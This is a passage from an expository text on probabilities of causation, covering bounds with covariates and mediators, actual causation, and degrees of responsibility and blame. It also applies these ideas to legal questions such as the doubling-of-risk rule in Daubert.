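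Using more covariates soon leaves too few people in each stratum. In a simulation that Deja cites, 15 yes-or-no characteristics gave 32,768 possible combinations. With five million people each in the experimental and observational data, only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both. Deja's own method sorts people into a few strata that keep as much information as possible about how they choose and respond. In simulations with 1,500 people, it achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing that the full set of covariates would allow.

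Leaving out a covariate is harmless when there is no confounding, since the bounds are then only wider than they need to be. When the covariate is a confounder, leaving it out can give the wrong answer. Musio and Dawid construct an example with two equally large groups, which we can call the vulnerable and the protected:

| Group | Share who are exposed | Ill if exposed | Ill if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
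| Vulnerable | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Protected | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Among exposed people, 68% are ill (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The share is also 68% among unexposed people, most of whom belong to the protected group. An analyst who ignored the groups would find a risk ratio of 1 and put PN between 0 and 0.47.

But most exposed people are vulnerable, and the exposure raises their risk from 20% to 80%. The correct bounds for an exposed person who is ill, even if we don't know their group, are 0.71 and 1. The two intervals do not overlap. A court that used the wrong one would conclude that the exposure probably made no difference, when it probably caused the illness.

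### Mediators

A *mediator* is a variable on the path from the exposure to the outcome. Suppose that an exposure makes people ill only by removing a protective substance from their blood. The figures come from Musio and Dawid, though the substance does not:

| | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Have the substance | 75% | 97.5% |
| Become ill | 30% | 12% |

People with the substance become ill 10% of the time, and people without it become ill 90% of the time. The risk ratio is 30/12 = 2.5, so without data on the mediator, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between 0.6 and 1.

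The upper bound of 1 could be reached only if the exposure caused all 30 illnesses per 100 exposed people, and the mediator data rule this out. Only 25 of the 100 lack the substance, so the exposure removed it from at most 25 people. Its absence made at most 90% of them ill, which is 22.5 people. The model also allows the opposite route, in which the exposure gives people the substance and the substance makes them ill, but this adds at most 0.25 illnesses per 100. The exposure therefore caused at most 22.75 of the 30 illnesses, which lowers the upper bound to 0.76. The lower bound stays at 0.6.

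So far we have not looked at the mediator in the person whose case we are judging. Dawid and colleagues imagine a chain in Ann's case from prescription to taking the medicine to recovery. Suppose children can get the medicine only with a prescription, and everyone who takes it recovers. To match the original recovery rates, half of the children with a prescription must take the medicine, and one third of children must recover without it.

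If we learn that Ann took the medicine, the prescription was certainly necessary for her to take it. Taking it was necessary for her recovery with probability 2/3, since one child in three would have recovered anyway. The probability that the prescription caused her recovery is therefore 2/3. If we learn that she never took the medicine, that probability is 0.

Dawid and colleagues prove that 2/3 is the highest lower bound that any evidence about mediators could give for Ann, if the exposure works only through a single chain with no confounding at any step. In general, this limit is the share of people who do not have the outcome without the exposure. If more than half of untreated patients recover, no evidence about mediators can guarantee that PN for a treated patient who recovered is above one half.

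Historians and political scientists often try to establish what caused an event by tracing it through many intermediate steps. Even a long series of steps can leave the answer uncertain, because the chain could have broken at any of them. Suppose Ann's chain has five identical steps. For the overall effect to be one third, the average effect at each step must be about 0.8. The lower bound on the probability of causation is then about 0.89 for each step but only 0.89^5, or about 0.56, for the whole chain. Even with infinitely many identical steps, all observed and all favourable, the bound rises only to 0.58.

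Ignoring a mediator never makes the bounds wrong, only wider. Musio and Dawid compare this with ignoring a covariate in an example where sex, the covariate, could affect vaccination, the thickness of the blood and thrombosis:

| Analysis | Bounds on PN |
|---|---|
| Uses the mediator and the covariate | 0 to 0.21 |
| Ignores the mediator | 0 to 0.53 |
| Ignores the covariate | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| Ignores both | 0.29 to 0.97 |

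### Partial causal diagrams

Researchers who know only part of a causal graph, and have measured different covariates in different studies, can still bound probabilities of causation. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, turn each piece of knowledge into a constraint on the possible responses and compute the bounds that satisfy all the constraints. For instance, their method can combine one dataset on age with another on income, even if no dataset contains both.

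They tested it on 1,000 randomly generated distributions for each graph. With six covariates, the average distance between the bounds on PNS was 0.397 using only the exposure and the outcome, 0.325 with the best single covariate, and 0.317 with the covariates combined, so most of the gain came from one covariate. With one confounder and one mediator, the distance fell from 0.283 to 0.242 with the confounder alone and to 0.231 with both.

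Mediators also make the bounds harder to compute, because the constraints then involve products of unknown probabilities. The problem is no longer a linear program, so a solver can stop at a local optimum and return bounds that are too narrow.

### Outcomes with more than two values

Many exposures and outcomes have more than two levels. Shu, Lei and Li (2027), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, extend the use of covariates and mediators to such cases. In an invented study of 900 people and a drug to prevent diabetes, they ask how many people would stay free of diabetes if they took the drug regularly, develop prediabetes if they took it occasionally, and develop diabetes if they never took it.

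After adjusting for family history, each of these three outcomes would occur in more than half of the population at the relevant dose. The company takes this as evidence that the drug works, and the bounds calculated without family history, 0 and 0.551, are consistent with that. Taking family history into account lowers the upper bound to 0.033.

The reason is that each stratum almost entirely lacks one part of the pattern:

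| Family history | Free of diabetes with regular use | Prediabetes with occasional use | Diabetes with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | 77% | 93% | **3%** |
| More distant relatives only | **3%** | 83% | 93% |
| Parent, sibling or child | 80% | **3%** | 90% |

A person who fits the whole pattern must fit all three parts, so at most about 3% of each stratum can fit the whole pattern. The three majorities consist largely of different people.

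For continuous outcomes, monotonicity may no longer give a single value. In *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) study 4,642 births in Pennsylvania. They ask how many of the babies who weighed at least 3,000 grams and whose mothers did not smoke would have weighed less than 2,500 grams if their mothers had smoked.

Assuming that adjusting for the mothers' measured characteristics removes all confounding, the estimated bounds are 0.063 and 0.143. If smoking never increases a baby's weight (monotonicity), the upper bound falls to 0.088. The bounds still differ because monotonicity implies that a baby of 3,100 grams would have weighed no more if the mother had smoked, but not whether the weight would have fallen below 2,500 grams. If both thresholds were the same, the outcome would in effect be binary, and monotonicity would again give an exact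 value.

Chaoge and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption, that babies who are heavy under one condition also tend to be heavy under the other. This is plausible because a mother's genes and general health affect the baby's weight whether or not she smokes. With a standard statistical model of that dependence, the upper bound is 0.097. So if no confounding remains and we ignore sampling error, then for at least 85% of these babies, the mother's not smoking did not make the difference between weighing at least 3,000 grams and weighing less than 2,500.

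### How much data the bounds require

The bounds are estimates, so estimation error adds to the uncertainty left by the gap between them. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* that a trial and an observational study with 1,921 people each are enough, even in the worst case, to estimate the upper bound on PNS to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An earlier method required 6,147 people in each.

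Estimating PN can take far more data, because its formula divides by P(X=1, Y=1), the share of the population who had both the exposure and the outcome. In Mr A's case that share is 0.001, so any error in the trial's death rate is multiplied by a thousand in the lower bound. To estimate the bound to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, we would need to know the death rate without the drug to within 0.0001, which would take more than five million people in the trial's control group.

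## Judging a single case when the facts are uncertain

The probability of necessity (PN) leaves out preempting causes, such as Suzy's throw when Billy throws too. To include them we need a definition of actual causation as well as a probability distribution. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, combines the two by putting probabilities on the models and contexts that might be the true ones. With a single model, the calculation has three steps:

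1. Update the distribution over contexts on the evidence.
2. Apply the definition of actual cause in each remaining context.
3. Add up the probabilities of the contexts in which the event was a cause.

Urbaniak and colleagues discuss Pearl's formula for the probability, given the evidence, that X = x caused Y = y. The numerator is the probability of the contexts that fit the evidence and in which X = x caused Y = y. The denominator is the probability of all the contexts that fit the evidence.

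Suppose we know that Suzy threw and the bottle broke, but not whether Billy threw. Two contexts fit these facts, with prior probabilities of 0.45 (both threw) and 0.05 (only Suzy threw). Dividing each by their total gives 0.9 and 0.1. Suzy's throw is an actual cause in both contexts, so the probability that it broke the bottle is 1. It is a but-for cause only if Billy didn't throw, so its probability of necessity (PN) is 0.1.

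If we know instead that Billy threw and the bottle broke, the contexts "both" and "only Billy" are equally likely. His throw is a cause only when he threw alone, and then it is also a but-for cause, so the probability that it was a cause and the probability that it was a but-for cause are both 0.5.

The passer-by who knows only that the bottle is broken gets different answers again:

| Evidence | Event | Probability that it was an actual cause | Probability that it was a but-for cause |
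|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy threw, bottle broke | Suzy's throw | 1 | 0.1 |
| Billy threw, bottle broke | Billy's throw | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottle broke | Suzy's throw | 0.526 | 0.053 |
| Bottle broke | Billy's throw | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The passer-by should think it slightly more likely that Suzy broke the bottle than that Billy did. But Billy is nine times as likely as Suzy to have made a difference to whether the bottle broke.

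Since a but-for cause is always an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, PN can't exceed the probability of actual causation, so any lower bound on PN is also a lower bound on that probability. An upper bound on PN, however, may be lower than the probability of actual causation. For example, a trial that randomized Suzy's throws would put her PN at exactly 0.1, even though the probability that she broke the bottle is 1.

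All of this assumes that Suzy's rock arrives first when both throw. Halpern points out that the context could determine who hits first. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first 70% of the time when both throw. If she threw and the bottle broke, the probability that her throw was the cause is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. The corresponding figure for Billy rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Their PNs and average effects stay the same, because the bottle still breaks on the same afternoons. So we couldn't learn the 70% from a record of throws and broken bottles, however long, and somebody would have to observe which rock hits first.

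### Combining witnesses with Pearl's probabilities

Applying the definition in every context soon becomes too slow because each application requires a search for a witness. In September 2026, Urbaniak and colleagues proposed *probabilistic causal impact* (PCI), a score that replaces this search with random sampling. They introduce it with the example of an imaginary bank.

The Old Boys' Club Bank checks credit only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is turned down. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause, because as a man she would have failed the check, and as a woman with good credit she would still have been rejected. Under the 2015 version, however, her gender is an actual cause, because if we change her gender while holding fixed that she did not fail a credit check, she gets the loan. Her credit is not a cause, because changing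 it would not get her the loan, whatever else we hold fixed at its actual value.

In the probabilistic version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it doesn't check. Men who pass the check always get the loan, and 5% of those who fail get it anyway. Women who pass get it 90% of the time, and women who fail never do. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each sex have bad credit.

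To score Alice's gender, PCI repeats four steps many times:

1. Draw the background conditions at random.
2. Draw a random set of suspected causes that includes gender (either gender alone or gender and credit), and decide at random whether to hold the failed check at its actual value.
3. Run the model twice under those conditions, once with the suspects at their actual values and once with them changed.
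4. Score 1 if the bank rejects her in the first run and accepts her in the second, and 0 otherwise.

The score is the average, scaled by how often a random set of suspects would include gender. The table compares this score with other measures. Its third row applies the three-step calculation from the start of this section, using the 2015 version.

| Measure | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect on getting a loan | 0.383 | 0.518 |
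| PN, given Alice's other characteristic | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Probability of actual causation | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| PCI, never holding the failed check fixed | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| PCI, sometimes holding it fixed | 0.263 | 0.199 |

PN for gender is so low because a man with Alice's credit would get a loan only if the bank checked his credit and then overlooked the result, which has probability 0.9 × 0.05. Credit therefore has a higher PN than gender, although there is an 80% chance that the bank never looked at Alice's credit. The average effects give the same ranking.

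Most of the 0.71 comes from the 70% of cases in which the bank would have checked Alice as a man but did not check her as a woman. Her gender is an actual cause in all of these. In another 20%, the bank would have checked her either way, and being a man would have saved her in only 5% of these cases, which adds 0.01. In the last 10%, the bank would not have checked her either way, so her gender made no difference.

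PCI also puts gender first, but only when it can hold the failed check fixed. The gap is small because the score deliberately gives some credit to causes that another cause preempted. More than three quarters of the score for Alice's credit comes from conditions in which the bank never checked it. Changing her gender and credit together would have got her the loan in those conditions, and both variables share in that success. The score also depends on how the analyst draws the sets. (The worked figures apply the two-thirds chance of including a variable twice. The paper's own sampling procedure would give 0.394 and 0.298, in the same order.)

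For a model as small as the bank's, 0.71 and 0.18 seem the better answer to what caused Alice's rejection. PCI is more useful for large models. In tests with a one-hour limit, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables, while PCI reached between 73 and 145. With 89 variables, PCI still identified the right cause 85% of the time. Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a set of variables is an actual cause exactly when it has a positive score and no smaller set within it does. Like the three-step calculation, PCI requires a full causal model, whereas the bounds on PN require only data and a few assumptions.

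### Responsibility and blame

An event either is or is not a cause in a given context, even if we are unsure which context is the true one. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) introduces the *degree of responsibility* to distinguish a voter whose candidate wins 11–0 from one whose candidate wins 6–5. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose actual values we have to change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

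The definition builds on the earlier Halpern-Pearl versions, which allow such changes. Under those versions, each vote in the 11–0 election is a cause. Five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining votes was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For a voter on the winning side, responsibility is 1 in a 6–5 election and 1/501 in a 1001–0 election. Under the 2015 version, no single vote in the 11–0 election is a cause, but any six together are, and dividing that joint cause equally among them again gives 1/6 each.

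Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle is 1 in the five-variable model. The bottle depends on her throw when we hold BH (whether Billy's rock hits) at its actual value of 0, so k, the number of changes needed, is 0. In the three-variable model we have to change Billy's throw, so her responsibility is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also consider banning unreasonable settings, such as the one in the five-variable model where Billy's rock misses although nothing stops it. With that ban, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 in both models.

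The degree of responsibility measures how much redundancy there was, which is useful to engineers. If each of three components could do a job alone and all three work, each has responsibility 1/3, and the system can survive the loss of any two. It is less obvious that a person's responsibility should fall because other people were ready to do the same thing.

An agent's *degree of blame* is its expected degree of responsibility over the models and contexts it considered possible before acting. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman who fires them has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

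Their example for Suzy has her considering four situations equally likely before she throws:

| Situation | Her responsibility if she throws |
|---|---|
| The bottle is already broken | 0 |
| Both rocks will hit at the same moment | 1/2 |
| Her rock will hit first | 1 |
| Billy will not throw | 1 |

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. This differs from the probability that her throw was an actual cause because we calculate blame from her beliefs before the throw, and the probability from everything we have learned since. A marksman who was wrongly certain that his rifle held blanks would have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

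The degree of blame also depends on whose beliefs we use. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure, and the doctor had never heard of this side effect. Relative to what he believed, his blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the side effect was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what he would have believed had he done so and known of the side effect, his blame is high.

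Neither number is a moral judgement, because Chockler and Halpern leave out the agent's intentions and the other actions the agent could have taken. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define blameworthiness and intention relative to a probability distribution over causal models and a utility function over outcomes. They base judgements of moral responsibility on these two concepts and actual causation.

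### The polluted river

Halpern suggested degrees of responsibility and blame for the river into which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and company B dumps 60. The definition gives these degrees of responsibility for the dead fish:

| Amount that kills the fish | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 | 1 |
| 80 kg | 1 | 1/2 or 0 |
| 50 kg | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the threshold is 120 kilograms, each company's share of the pollutant is a but-for cause. A's share is also a but-for cause if the threshold is 80. If it is 50, either company's share makes a difference only once the other's is removed, so each company has responsibility 1/2.

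When 80 kilograms are enough, B's responsibility is 1/2 if A could have dumped 50, because one change then makes the outcome depend on B, and 0 if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing. The degrees of responsibility therefore have the same awkward feature as the earlier definitions. They also don't reflect how much each dumped. When 50 kilograms are enough, A and B are equally responsible, and they would still be if A had dumped a thousand.

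Degree of blame works better in B's case. Suppose B knows that the threshold is 80 kilograms and thinks it equally likely that A will dump nothing, 50 or 100. If A dumps nothing, B's 60 kilograms will not kill the fish. If A dumps 50, B's share will be a but-for cause of their death. If A dumps 100, it will not be a cause under the 2015 version. B's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, even if A in fact dumps 100 and B does not cause the death. This fits the intuition that B risked killing the fish, and the result doesn't depend on amounts that nobody expected A to dump.

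The threshold could also be uncertain. Suppose the fish are dead and biologists consider thresholds of 120, 80 and 50 kilograms equally likely. The probability that A's dumping was a but-for cause is 2/3, because the fish would have survived without it at the two higher thresholds. For B the probability is 1/3. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, both companies were certainly causes if A could have dumped 50 kilograms. A court that asked whether each company was more likely than not a but-for cause would find only A liable.

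### General and specific causation in court

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts ask whether the substance can cause the disease (*general causation*) and whether it caused this claimant's disease (*specific causation*). The women who sued over Lipitor had to establish both.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* discusses benfluorex, a diabetes drug that the French company Servier sold as Mediator and that many people took to suppress their appetite. In 2010 a French health agency attributed about 500 deaths over 30 years to it. In the paper's hypothetical case, a woman with unexplained heart valve disease sues the manufacturer. Her expert cites studies showing that benfluorex can cause the disease, but the court has to decide whether it caused hers.

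One of those studies followed more than a million diabetic patients and found a risk ratio of 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 4.0. If nothing confounds the comparison, the woman's PN is at least 1 − 1/3.1, or about 0.68. At the lower limit of the interval, the bound falls to about 0.58.

The woman must also resemble the people in the study. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain the problem using Ann, who took aspirin for a headache. Someone who knows only that she took it may infer that her headache was bad, and that she was therefore less likely than the people in a trial to recover, with or without the aspirin. A court is in the same position, so it needs enough background information about the claimant to compare her fairly with the people in the study.

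A disease can have more than one cause, so evidence that something else caused it is not, by itself, evidence that the defendant did not. Dawid and colleagues give the example of Ted, who smoked for 20 years beside a busy, polluted road and developed lung cancer. His smoking and the pollution could both be causes, so the probabilities that each caused his cancer can add up to more than 1. If his cancer needed both, each was certainly a but-for cause.

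Which hypothetical world to compare with the actual one can be a matter of policy. When American public authorities sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, the companies could argue that smokers die early and so save the health service money. According to *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, courts usually refused to hear this defence. They compared the actual costs with those in a hypothetical world where people lived just as long but were healthier because they smoked less, even though no intervention on smoking alone would produce that world.

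### The doubling-of-risk rule

In civil cases, claimants usually have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Many courts have translated this into a statistical rule that the exposure must have more than doubled the risk.

The best-known example is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided in 1995. Two children had been born with limb defects after their mothers took the anti-nausea drug Bendectin during pregnancy. About one baby in a thousand has such defects, so the court required evidence that the rate among babies whose mothers took the drug was more than two in a thousand, which is a risk ratio above 2. None of the families' experts put the ratio that high, and the manufacturer won. The court added that a ratio below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

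Without confounding, a risk ratio above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity (PN) is above one half. But Dawid and colleagues point out that PN can still be above one half when the ratio is below 2.

Suppose 30 in 1,000 exposed people and 20 in 1,000 unexposed people get a disease, so the risk ratio is 1.5. If the exposure never prevents the disease in anyone (monotonicity), PN is exactly 1/3, and the court's remark is correct. Now suppose the exposure protects 5 of the 20 people in every 1,000 who would have become ill without it. Then only 15 of the 30 exposed cases would have happened anyway, and PN is 1/2. If it protects all 20, PN is 1. For a rare disease, the upper bound on PN from a trial is 1, so no risk ratio, however low, can by itself rule out specific causation.

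Such protection is more plausible for some exposures than for others. It would be strange for asbestos to prevent lung cancer in a quarter of the people who would otherwise get it. But a drug that treats one cause of heart disease while creating another could easily prevent the disease in some people and cause it in others.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a different objection in 1988, which holds even under monotonicity. The 10 extra cases per 1,000 exposed people are *excess cases*, which would not have occurred without the exposure. But the exposure may also have contributed to some of the other 20, for example by bringing on the disease years earlier. If it contributed to 10 of them, it contributed to two thirds of all cases among exposed people, and if it contributed to all 20, it contributed to every case. The risk ratio is 1.5 either way, and Greenland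 and Robins argued that researchers can't determine the correct share from epidemiological data without assumptions about the biology.

This is preemption in a medical setting, and Suzy shows how far wrong the rule can go. The risk ratio for her throws is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Her throws never save the bottle, so monotonicity holds. A court that applied the rule would conclude that she probably did not break the bottle, although she breaks it every time she throws. (Billy's ratio is exactly 2, so the rule would just clear him as well.)

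The rule's defenders can reply that the legal test is but-for causation, that excess cases are the right measure of it, and that if the exposure merely brought a disease forward, this should affect how much compensation the claimant gets. But an illness at 50 is a different outcome from an illness at 70, which weakens this reply. If the court asks about illness by the age of 50, the exposure may well have been a but-for cause.

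*Daubert* contains a more practical defence of the rule. The court admitted that the rule would deny compensation to some people whom a drug had injured, but pointed out that dropping it would compensate many people whom the drug had not injured. In the example with a risk ratio of 1.5 and monotonicity, rejecting all 30 claims would be wrong in 10 cases, while accepting them all would be wrong in 20. That calculation counts only but-for causes. If contributing is enough for liability, and the exposure contributed to more than 5 of the other 20 cases, accepting all the claims would produce fewer mistakes.

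The court also allowed claimants to meet the threshold by using a more suitable comparison group. It imagined a claimant who does not drink and has an injury that either smoking or drinking can cause. Smoking might raise the risk by only half in the general population, where drinking accounts for many of the injuries, but more than double it among non-drinkers. The figure for non-drinkers would be the right one for her. Using it addresses the problem of relying on an average over different people, but not Greenland and Robins's objection, because the number of excess cases among non-drinkers can still be smaller than the number to which smoking contributed.
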